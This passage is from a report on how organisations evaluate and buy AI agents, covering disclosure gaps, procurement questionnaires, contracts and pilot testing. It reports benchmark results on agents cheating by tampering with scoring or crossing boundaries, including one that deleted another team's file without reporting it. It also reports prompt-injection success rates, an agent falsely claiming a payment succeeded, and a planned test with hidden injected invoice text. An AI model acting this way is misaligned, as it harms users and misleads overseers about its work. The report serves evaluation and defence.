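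The settlement dealt with these gaps by requiring Pieces, for five years, to disclose what any such metric in its marketing means and how the company calculated it, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including risks to patients. It may leave out the explanation of a metric if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. A hospital would then have better grounds to trust the number but might still not know what it counts.

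Pieces argued in its defence that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries, and that the company had spent several years building its own system. This is a fair point, because if one vendor calls a wrong dosage severe and another calls it moderate, their rates aren't comparable even if both count honestly. But the lack of a standard makes it more important for each vendor to publish its own definitions.

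### How little the makers of agents publish

Pieces gave a figure that could be disputed, but most of the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index have no public safety results.

For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and looked up 45 fields of information about each, from its price and legal owner to its emergency stop and safety tests, or 1,350 fields in all. Seven researchers divided the work by field, so that one person judged the same question for every agent, and at least one other reviewed each entry. They had to settle disagreements over 37 entries. They relied on public documents, demos and correspondence with the companies, and ran no tests of their own. The entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025, according to the index's *Further Details*.

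The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each of 30 agents. By the current count on its website, the researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. The gaps are concentrated in the eight safety fields, where a buyer most needs information, and 135 of those 240 entries were empty. These fields cover guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmark results, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

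| Kind of agent | Agents | Safety entries | Entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agents, such as Claude Code | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity Comet | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Business agents, such as Salesforce Agentforce | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |

Developers published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing the developer's safety tests and the risks it found. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also build the underlying models. Other agents may use a well-documented model, but the model's card doesn't cover tools and permissions added later.

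Business agents do worst partly because their makers think of safety differently. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms mostly treat safety as data security and compliance with standards, and leave many safeguards to the customer. Platforms can also argue, with some justification, that they can't publish one failure rate for thousands of agents that customers have configured differently, though they could still publish the rate for a typical configuration. Makers of nine of the 30 agents published capability benchmarks, often without any safety results.

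The number of empty fields is only a rough measure of openness. A filled field may contain no result. HubSpot, for instance, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent platform, but not how the firm did it or what it found. A field may also be empty because there is nothing to report, as when an agent has had no known incidents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and one of those fields records its known incidents.

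A company with an empty field may still have run tests. The researchers wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. But a buyer with only public information can't tell a company that keeps its results private from one that never ran a test.

Users' complaints fill some of the gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public reports of misbehaving agents from sites where programmers discuss their work, and uses a language model to sort them. Of 3,607 reports, the model rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 1,468 as negligible. Nobody has verified the incidents. The collection also doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because people rarely post about them. A buyer can therefore use it to decide which harms to test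 for, such as destructive actions, which appear in 17% of the reports, but not to estimate how often an agent causes them.

### A public comparison of cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a website that publishes rates with denominators for many models at once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and the one closest to agents' daily work measures how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published it for 20 models, of which these are a selection:

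| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

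Something close to this happened at PocketOS and Replit, so buyers have good reason to fear the kind of failure the benchmark covers. The difference between models at opposite ends of the table is too large to be noise, but differences are less certain near the top, where the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The cheating rate doesn't include honest mistakes, such as an invoice agent misreading a total or picking the wrong supplier, so an agent could score 0% while failing every task. The rate also isn't weighted by severity. Deleting a file that another team needs counts the same as taking a harmless shortcut.

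The average can also hide how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A buyer can rule out the first model for one kind of work and use it for the rest, but can't do that with the second. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which should help buyers tell the two apart.

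Any count of cheating depends on how well the tester can detect it. UK AISI, the British institute that ran the 2025 contest with Gray Swan, uses a language model to check the full record of each run in its own evaluations for cheating. It treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they don't end up in the training data for new models. This makes the scores harder to game, but buyers also find it harder to judge how closely the tasks resemble their own work. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

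A startup that builds its agent on GPT-6.2 Astra can't adopt the 0.8% as its own, because its agent has a different harness and different tools. If several of its agents work together, Vaid's results are another reason to measure again. The figure is more useful for shortlisting models than for describing a finished product.

A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. The Gemini 4 models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but two of them resisted prompt injection best. An attacker who tried 15 different attacks had a 2.3% chance of getting at least one past Gemini 4 Argon and a 94.3% chance against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

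This rate is pass@k from the attacker's side, which counts a success if any of the k attempts works. Faisal's article misstates the denominator when it describes Nemotron as "attacked successfully in 94.3% of 15 attempts", as if about 14 of the 15 attacks had worked. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 94.3% chance of at least one success in 15 would mean that each attack worked about 17% of the time.

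## What procurement reviews ask vendors to show

In a procurement review, an organisation checks a product and its vendor before signing a contract. At this stage, the buyer can ask for failure rates the vendor hasn't published and refuse to sign without them. But the most widely used forms for these reviews grew out of security checks, and they focus much more on how a vendor protects data than on how often its product fails.

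### The steps of a review

Organisations arrange their reviews differently. A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices might go through these six steps:

| Step | Who supplies the answers | Main subject | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The finance team that wants the agent | What the agent will do and which systems it needs | IT or procurement staff |
| Security questionnaire | The vendor's staff | Protection of data and systems | The buyer's security staff and, for some answers, an outside auditor |
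| Legal and data terms | The vendor's lawyers and privacy staff | Where data goes, how long the vendor keeps it, who may train models on it | The buyer's lawyers, who see the wording but not the practice |
| Technical evaluation | The vendor's engineers | Connections, permissions and performance | The buyer's engineers, if they run the agent themselves |
| Contract | Negotiators on both sides | What the vendor owes if the agent fails | The buyer, if the contract gives it access to the evidence |
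| Renewal | The vendor and the finance team | Changes to the product, its price and its permissions | Anyone with access to the buyer's own logs |

Reviewers base their questions on how a product is described at intake. If the finance team describes an agent that pays invoices as "invoice software", reviewers may picture a program that only displays invoices and not ask what stops it from paying one twice.

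Reviews can also miss things when departments don't coordinate. In *Enterprises Are Handing Over Authority and Calling It a Software Purchase*, Barry quotes Chris Camacho, a co-founder of Abstract, who has seen reviews where IT assumed the business team had vetted the vendor, the business team assumed IT had dealt with access, and nobody had told the lawyers that the agent would process data on the buyer's behalf.

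Many agents may launch without a full review. Barry cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14% of agents went live with full security and IT approval, and one by the consultancy EY in which 15% of technology leaders insisted on full validation before launch. Most of his sources sell technology or advice in this area, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

### What the standard questionnaires ask

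A vendor can answer one long security questionnaire and send it to many customers, which saves work for both sides. American universities use the HECVAT, a form maintained by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. The current version has 321 questions, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells software for handling such forms. Of these questions, 69 are about privacy, 19 about accessibility for people with disabilities and 32 about AI.

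The AI questions apply only if a vendor declares that its product has AI features or will have them within 12 months. The file-transfer company LiquidFiles declared in its published *HECVAT* that it had no AI features and planned none, so it could mark every question on the AI tab "Not Applicable". That is reasonable for a product without AI, but the answer can go out of date. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), a guide for government buyers, warns that vendors often add AI to existing cloud products through routine updates.

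SaltyCloud's summary of the 32 AI questions lists policies, staff training, training data, logs, access limits and the ability to switch AI features off as topics. It doesn't mention success rates, measures of how much harm failures do or records of past incidents. The question closest to an agent's daily work is whether a person must review and approve actions before the AI carries them out, as paraphrased in HECVAT Pro's unofficial guide, *Human Oversight for AI Actions*. The guide lists the question as critical, with the top weight of 10.

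The invoice agent's seller could truthfully answer that a clerk approves every payment. That answer is useful, but the buyer can't tell from it how many wrong payments the agent will send to the clerk or how many of those the clerk will approve. HECVAT Pro warns about staff who approve whatever the AI proposes.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a questionnaire of similar length called the AI-CAIQ. It has 320 questions based on 247 controls in 18 subject areas (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A control is a safeguard or procedure that an organisation is supposed to have. Thirteen of the controls concern the security of the model itself, including protection against prompt injection attacks.

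One sample question in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" Vendors get space to justify each answer and provide evidence. But a vendor could answer yes and attach minutes of the annual review even if its agent pays the wrong account twice a month.

Large companies often use the SIG, a licensed questionnaire from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. The full version has several hundred questions in about 20 areas of risk. Rescana, which sells risk software, says the separate AI section first appeared in the 2025 edition. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) announced that the 2026 edition would refer to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which again concerns the vendor's procedures more than its product's results.

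This emphasis makes sense partly because a vendor encrypts data in the same way for all its customers, so one answer serves them all, whereas an agent's failure rate depends on each customer's invoices and settings. Asking about access limits can also prevent serious harm, and might have uncovered the key that led to PocketOS losing its database. A good security review can limit the damage an agent does, but it reveals little about how often the agent will fail.

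Privacy and legal reviewers add other questions. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) applies only to products whose generative AI a customer can't switch off. Its stated subjects are security, privacy, copyright, bias, fairness, transparency and environmental impact. A vendor could satisfy a reviewer on all seven even if its agent often fails at its job.

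### What public buyers ask

Public bodies have written some of the more thorough forms. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) has 18 questions, each with examples of a weak and a strong answer. The GovAI Coalition, whose members include hundreds of American public agencies, offers them its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a template with 18 fields and six further questions that the vendor fills in during procurement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compares part of it to a nutrition label. In July 2026, GovRAMP, which lists cloud products for government buyers, released its *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), a form with 37 items.

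The table counts each question by its main subject and leaves out those on other matters, such as contact details.

| Form | Data, privacy or security | Task success or errors | Repeated runs | Severity of actual failures | Past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue University, 18 questions | 4 | 3 | None | None | Part of one question |
| GovAI Coalition, 24 fields and questions | 2 | 6 | None | None | None |
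| GovRAMP, 37 items | 9 | None | None | None | None |

Of the three forms, only the GovAI Coalition's has more questions about performance than about data. Vendors must describe their test data and the conditions that make errors more likely, and the form includes the question "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Other questions cover whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy and whether the agency can read the study. But the form doesn't require vendors to say how many tests they ran or how they chose the result, so they can report the best of ten runs.

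GovRAMP's form has the opposite gap. Like the GovAI Coalition's form, it asks what the AI does ("What core decision(s) or actions does the AI system automate or support?"). But the invoice agent's seller could answer all 37 items honestly without revealing that the agent sends one payment in 500 to the wrong account. The only likely place to disclose this is an open question about "known risks or limitations", which a vendor can answer by writing that AI sometimes makes mistakes.

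GovRAMP wants answers under 500 characters, which is enough room for a good one. The seller's statement about 200 invoices run five times each, quoted earlier as a good example, has about 430. GovRAMP describes the form as a first point of contact, not a full procurement tool, and in its buyers' guide, it suggests also requesting the GovAI Coalition's template. An agency that uses both will learn more about how the vendor handles data and how well the vendor thinks the agent works.

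GovRAMP's guide tells agencies to "lead with data" and settle how the vendor handles it before evaluating any feature. It lists eight questions on customer data and two on what the AI can do and whether it needs human confirmation. This order makes sense for a tool that summarises confidential documents, but for an agent that can spend public money, the two questions about actions deserve at least as much time as those about data.

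The *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, contains 146 questions, each tied to one of ten stages of project approval. Of these, 47 apply to every project, another 95 apply to high-risk systems, and four apply only to generative AI. A team with a low-risk tool can therefore skip most of the questions, but a team that underestimates its agent's risk at the start will miss them too.

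### Who checks the answers

A completed questionnaire is mainly the vendor's own account. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* says the person who knows the product best should answer, which may mean passing the form among several employees. A university then scores the answers against its own policies. It can mark down a vague answer, but a confident false answer may score as well as a true one.

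An outside auditor may have checked some of the controls. According to EDUCAUSE, most universities accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor's review of a company's controls over a period of months, as an authoritative independent review. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry lists self-assessments at Level 1 and third-party audits at Level 2. One AI vendor's Level 1 entry, *Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), describes the self-assessment form as a set of yes/no questions. A buyer who knows only that a vendor is in the registry could mistake a self-assessment for an audit.

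Even when a vendor's answers have been audited, the buyer still needs to compare them with the planned use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells customers to verify what providers attest and to look in audit reports for gaps that matter to their own use. But the *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from HSCC, an American health-industry council, warns that a model's integrity is difficult to verify and that hospitals often can't see which AI components came from subcontractors.

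Menne (2021) told other university security staff in an email, *HECVAT*, that most vendors needed a few attempts to give the answers his office was looking for, and that two had refused to fill in the full form. This is one office's experience, from before the form had AI questions. Some reviewers now use AI to help read the answers, and EDUCAUSE (2026) offered a session in August on using generative AI to analyse completed forms and write follow-up questions. Reviewers can use a language model to find evasive or contradictory answers, but not to confirm from the form alone that a vendor ran the test it describes.

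Vendors also complete many forms before they meet the buyer. The University of Massachusetts system, for example, encourages AI suppliers to keep a completed HECVAT on file because this speeds up the contract. But a form completed in advance can't describe the permissions each customer will grant.

Purdue tries to get better evidence by showing vendors what a good answer looks like. Its example of a good safety answer describes staff who tried ten times to trick a chatbot into revealing salary data. The chatbot failed twice, so the team changed its instructions before release. This is far better than the weak example, which relies on the underlying model's safety features, but it omits whether the team tested again. If the change had no effect and the chatbot still failed 20% of the time, it would pass all ten new attempts about 11% of the time.

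The model answer on performance has a similar flaw. Staff rated the AI's summaries of 50 meetings at 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy. If they gave 44 summaries a 5 and the other six a 1, the average would be about 4.5, even though about one summary in eight would be nearly useless. A reviewer should ask for the number of bad results as well as the average.

Purdue's example of human oversight is more convincing because the software blocks every AI-drafted email until a staff member has edited it and ticked a box. Supervisors also audit 10% of the emails each month. The same audit would be a weak safeguard for the invoice agent. If two of a month's 1,000 payments go to the wrong account, a random 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including either.

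### Banks and the model-risk gap

American regulators have long expected banks to validate and monitor the models they use for decisions such as lending, a practice called model risk management. But the new guidance that federal banking agencies issued in April 2026, SR 26-2, does not cover generative and agentic AI, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026).

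A bank can still test an agent just as thoroughly, but its reviewers can't cite this guidance when a vendor asks why they want independent validation. Hsu, a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and his colleagues argue that the exclusion makes it harder for regulators and banks to discuss the risks in common terms. They are proposing a reporting format to address this problem, so they have some incentive to overstate it.

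Their paper also shows why reviewing a vendor's product once may not be enough. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. When a bank buys such a platform from a vendor, the procurement review happens before most of the agents exist. Hsu and colleagues point out that a vendor's documents can show what the product is capable of, but the bank's own settings determine what an installed agent can reach and do.

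### Contract terms that turn claims into obligations

A vendor's answer on a form may have no legal force unless the contract includes it. In a summary of its 2026 chapter on AI procurement, the law firm Lewis Silkin calls contracts the main way to allocate risk while the rules lag behind the technology. Its list of terms includes audit rights, incident handling and control over model changes. The contract for an invoice agent should at least cover acceptance, changes, incidents, audits and liability.

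**Acceptance criteria** state what the agent must achieve before the buyer has to accept and pay for it. A contract could require the agent to process 1,000 of the buyer's invoices without sending money to the wrong account. An agent that makes this error on one in 500 invoices would pass 13.5% of the time, while one that makes it on one in 5,000 would fail 18% of the time. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what happens after a failed test. If the vendor can repeat the test until it passes, the less reliable agent will probably pass within five attempts.

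Some buyers also tie payment to results after launch. In an opinion piece, *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, the consultant Sweeney (2026) recommends written success measures and contracts that make part of the vendor's fee depend on meeting them. Buyers need to choose the measure carefully. In the earlier example, an agent that could no longer hand doubtful invoices to a clerk made 40 more correct payments a month, but it also made eight more wrong ones, which would not be included in a count of correct payments.

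At €2 for each correct payment, the vendor would earn €80 more a month from that change. A deduction of more than €10 for each wrong payment would remove the incentive. The buyer would probably want a much larger deduction, since one misdirected payment can cost it thousands.

**Notice of changes** matters because an agent may change after it is accepted. GovRAMP's form has four items on whether administrators can delay a model update or return to an earlier version, and its guide also covers how much notice the vendor will give and which changes trigger it. A notice clause should also cover changes to the agent's instructions and tools, since these can affect results as much as the model does. In one of Purdue's sample answers, the team keeps its current version until the new model passes an internal test. A startup that uses another company's model may be unable to promise this, because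 it can't keep a version running after the supplier withdraws it.

**Incident reporting** tells a buyer about failures at other customers, which its own records don't show. If an agent makes a disastrous payment once in 50,000 invoices, a customer that receives 1,000 invoices a month may not see one for years, but a vendor with 200 such customers will see about four a month. If the vendor had to report serious incidents at other customers, without naming them, the buyer would learn of the problem within weeks.

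The contract has to define what counts as an incident, or the vendor will decide what to report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in how the industry measures AI risk, proposed a common classification to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The classification would sort incidents by source, how the system failed and the consequence. With these categories, a vendor couldn't easily dismiss a misdirected payment as "user error" when the agent had acted without authority.

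**Audit rights** let the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect test results and logs. A customer can also demand proof that a problem has been fixed, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* suggests checking whether vendors must provide it. These rights can conflict with privacy terms. In another of Purdue's model answers, the system permanently deletes all prompts and outputs after 30 days, which protects anyone who entered personal details by mistake. But if a supplier complains about a missing payment after 60 days, the record of what the agent did will be gone. The buyer could ask the vendor to delete personal details early and keep the record of actions for longer.

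**Liability** terms determine who pays for the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent costs €3,000 a month and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or €36,000. Two misdirected payments of €30,000 each would exceed the limit. A higher limit helps only if the vendor can pay, and a startup with a few months of cash left may not be able to. Purdue asks who is responsible if the AI makes a mistake, and its model answer names the director of admissions, who "retains final responsibility for all decisions". That answer identifies someone to complain to but doesn't establish whether the vendor owes anything.

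### What small buyers can obtain

A company that pays €3,000 a month may have little chance of changing a vendor's standard contract. Lewis Silkin says that large providers of language models rarely negotiate, while smaller suppliers' terms have gaps but are often more negotiable. This helps buyers of specialised agents, because many of the sellers are startups that need customers. However, these startups still can't pass on promises that their own model suppliers refuse to make.

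Buyers can also negotiate together. San José's privacy staff found that vendors hesitated to share information about privacy and data use, and learned that other agencies had the same problem. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies met in November 2023 and published their first templates the following March. Besides the FactSheet, these included standard contract clauses, which GovAI Coalition slides describe as a way to give agencies "more teeth" on AI. A vendor that wants to sell to many members has a reason to accept terms it might refuse to a single town.

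The GovAI Coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025, and members had submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, according to a coalition presentation (2025). These contracts typically let one public body buy on terms that another has negotiated. The figures are evidence that agencies want shared terms, but they don't measure how many vendors have accepted the AI clauses or reported a failure because of them. In an earlier version of the form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition also told vendors that their answers would go into a registry and might become public. A small agency could then read an answer that a larger one had obtained.

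A small company can take some precautions without the vendor's agreement. It can give the invoice agent a bank login that only allows it to prepare payments, or one with a daily limit of €5,000. It can also pay monthly, even at a higher price, so that it can leave after a bad month. With these measures the company saves less labour than it hoped, but they work even if the vendor breaks its promises or goes bankrupt.

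### Renewal

By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer has a year of its own logs, which are better evidence than the vendor's answers. The invoice agent's logs cover 12,000 invoices, so the finance team can count how many payments went wrong and how many the clerk had to fix. These counts are much more useful if the company measured its clerks' error rate before the agent arrived and can compare the two. Sweeney recommends agreeing on such a baseline before launch and limiting the renewal price in the first contract, because the vendor doesn't have to agree to either after signing.

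EDUCAUSE tells vendors to update their HECVAT questionnaire at least once a year, and in July 2025 it closed a shared index of completed forms, many of which had become outdated. Yearly updates suit an encryption policy better than an agent whose model may change several times a year, so the buyer should also ask for a list of every change since the last test.

An agent's permissions tend to grow during the year as staff connect it to more systems to solve immediate problems. Renewal is a natural time to remove the permissions it no longer needs. If the company decides not to renew, it has to cancel all of the agent's access keys. Camacho told Barry that companies usually answer "we think so" when he asks whether they have done this across every connected system.

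## Pilots and tests on the buyer's own work

A pilot gives the buyer some evidence from its own work before it commits, rather than a year later at renewal. The buyer can run the pilot on past cases in a copy of its systems, on live cases under supervision, or on both in turn.

### What a benchmark leaves open

Public benchmarks help buyers draw up a shortlist. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include one for accounting, in which agents work across accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. But the test doesn't include the buyer's suppliers, and it can't show how an agent copes with warehouse staff who type order numbers into the wrong field.

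Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that this preference limits benchmarks to clean tasks with definite answers. Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks, which hundreds of experts helped build. AI models matched the human experts soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. The essay suggests giving AI the work people do in their jobs and asking whether those people would use the result.

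In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from five areas of its own work, including graphic design and research on data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

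The November round is more useful to a buyer. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor level at analysing a data centre.

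A test of this size gives only a rough ranking, and Epoch's ranking may not hold for invoices. Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why there were no full successes. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Partial scores like these can make an agent look closer to ready than it is. Suppose an invoice agent has to get five details right on each invoice, and gets each detail right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, only about 90% of the invoices (0.98⁵) are entirely correct.

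Testing on another company's private work avoids some of the problems with public benchmarks, since the solutions aren't on the internet for a model to learn. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on ten programming tasks from companies' private code, in which Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8%. A buyer with different code and conventions could still get a very different result.

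### The same scenarios in two environments

Two testers may get different results on the same tasks because they built their test environments differently. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea examined this in a joint test reported in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 scenarios of ordinary work in which an agent could leak sensitive information without any attacker. In one, the agent had to send a meeting summary to people from two companies without showing the outsiders a note about possibly suing them.

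The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the scoring criteria, and then each built its own environment. They ran three unnamed models ten times on each scenario in both environments, for a total of 720 runs. This table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Model | Singapore's six scenarios, Singapore's environment | Same scenarios, Korea's environment | Korea's six scenarios, Singapore's environment | Same scenarios, Korea's environment |
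|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B, which dropped 23 points on Singapore's scenarios in the Korean environment. It handled data safely in at least 98% of the runs in both environments, so the drop came from completing fewer tasks correctly.

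Some individual scenarios also showed larger differences than the totals. In an employee-onboarding scenario, Model C met every criterion in 80% of the Korean runs but in no more than 40% of the Singaporean ones. The rankings also changed with the test environment. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's environment, while Model A met the most in Korea's environment.

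Some of this comes from small technical choices. Singapore simulated some tools that Korea ran as live services, and it left out 17 runs that hit its step limit. A seller that builds a replica of a buyer's finance system from a description will make many such choices, so the buyer should insist that the test use a copy of the real system.

### Designing a pilot for the invoice agent

The company in the running example has 12,000 invoices from the past year. It should draw the test cases from these itself, at random, and leave out any invoice that the seller used to set up the agent.

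If 5% of a company's invoices are foreign, a random sample of 1,500 contains only about 75 of them. The company can add another 425 foreign invoices to learn more about how the agent handles them, as long as it weights the results to match its usual mix of invoices. The agent from the earlier example, which fails on 2% of domestic invoices and 40% of foreign ones, would fail on about 12% of the enlarged set but only 3.9% of the company's daily work.

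Each invoice needs a correct answer, which may be to pay, to refuse or to ask a person. Staff can compare the agent's payments with those the clerks made at the time, then work out the correct answer only for the mismatches and for 100 random matches, in case the agent and the clerk made the same mistake. If 6% of the 1,500 invoices don't match, staff have 190 to check.

The agent must not be able to find the answers during the test. The company's ledger records how the clerks paid last year's invoices, so an agent tested on those invoices could copy the answers if it were connected to today's ledger. It should work in a copy of the systems as they stood before the invoices arrived. Signal65, an analyst firm that tests agents on long office tasks, generates a fresh environment for each run and keeps the answer key where the agent can't access it.

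A program can grade most of the results by comparing the amounts and account numbers in the test bank with the answer key, without relying on the agent's own report, which may be wrong. In the flight-booking scenario of Baek and colleagues, an agent said a payment had gone through when the browser showed no message confirming it, and then entered the unconfirmed flights in the user's calendar.

The company could use a language model to judge results that a program can't compare, such as emails to suppliers, and have people check a sample. In the joint test, human reviewers agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The criteria were mostly factual yes-or-no questions, which makes agreement easier. An AI judge does worse when it can't inspect the work properly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor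 Automation* describes a faked 3D image that a judge could expose only by opening the project file and examining the geometry.

The judge also needs to be able to mark a case "not tested". One agent in the joint test read only the titles of some software issues, not the text that contained the secrets. The AI judge counted this as safe, while the human reviewer said the agent's ability to protect the secrets had not been tested. Similarly, an invoice agent that crashes before it reaches the payment screen hasn't shown that it pays safely.

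Most invoices need only one run. To see how consistent the agent is, the company should run a random 100 of them five times each, clearing the agent's memory between runs. Repeated runs can't replace new cases, though. If the agent always fails on one supplier's invoices, the company won't find out unless the sample includes some of them.

Last year's invoices may include few of the events that cause the worst losses, so the company should add some deliberately without telling the seller which ones they are:

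- the same invoice arriving twice, in different formats
- a bank connection that fails just after the bank accepts a payment
- a familiar supplier with a new account number
- an invoice with no matching order
- hidden text in an invoice that tells the agent to pay someone else

If an agent passes all 20 cases of one kind, its failure rate on that kind could still be as high as 14%. Twenty cases are enough to catch an agent that pays again after every lost connection, but not one that does so occasionally. The company should report these results separately, because events such as lost connections are far more common in the test than in ordinary work.

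Before anyone sees a result, the two sides should agree on how serious each kind of error is and what will happen when it occurs. For live payments, the scale might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A payment in the wrong bookkeeping category | Count it and continue |
| Moderate | A second payment to a supplier who will return the money | Pause after the third in a month |
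| Severe | Money sent to a stranger's account, or a payment above the agent's limit | Stop at once |

The pilot also needs a fixed end. If the seller is allowed to fix problems and continue until the agent processes 300 invoices in a row without an error, an agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong will reach that target after about 1,900 invoices on average, even if it never improves.

Even a good agent may make a severe error during the pilot. If such an error stops the pilot, the company should look for the cause, which might be a bad supplier record, before judging the agent. If the seller then changes the agent, the test should start again with fresh invoices.

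### How many invoices it takes

The rarer the error a buyer needs to find, the larger the pilot must be. The figures in the table hold if errors occur at random and the sample resembles the real work.

| Invoices in the pilot | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of invoices | Chance if it affects 0.2% | Chance if it affects 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
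| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

For the agent that pays the wrong account once in 500 invoices, the company needs to test about 1,500 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. By the same calculation as for demonstrations, a pilot of 300 invoices without an error suggests only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean ten misdirected payments a month.

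Seeing an error is also much easier than measuring how often it happens. If the agent makes one such error in 1,500 invoices, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 59,000 to one in 270.

A buyer usually can't choose between two good agents by their rarest errors, because the comparison requires too many invoices. Telling an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% would require nearly 12,000 invoices for each agent, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Common events are easier to compare, and about 1,100 invoices each are enough to tell an agent that hands 5% of its work to a clerk from one that hands over 8%.

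These numbers are the main reason to start with past invoices. The agent could process 1,500 old invoices in a few days at most, whereas waiting for 1,500 new ones would take six weeks and put real money at risk. A firm with 100 invoices a month would need 15 months' worth. It will probably have to rely on the seller's records from other customers and keep the agent's payment limit low.

### Live work with a person's approval

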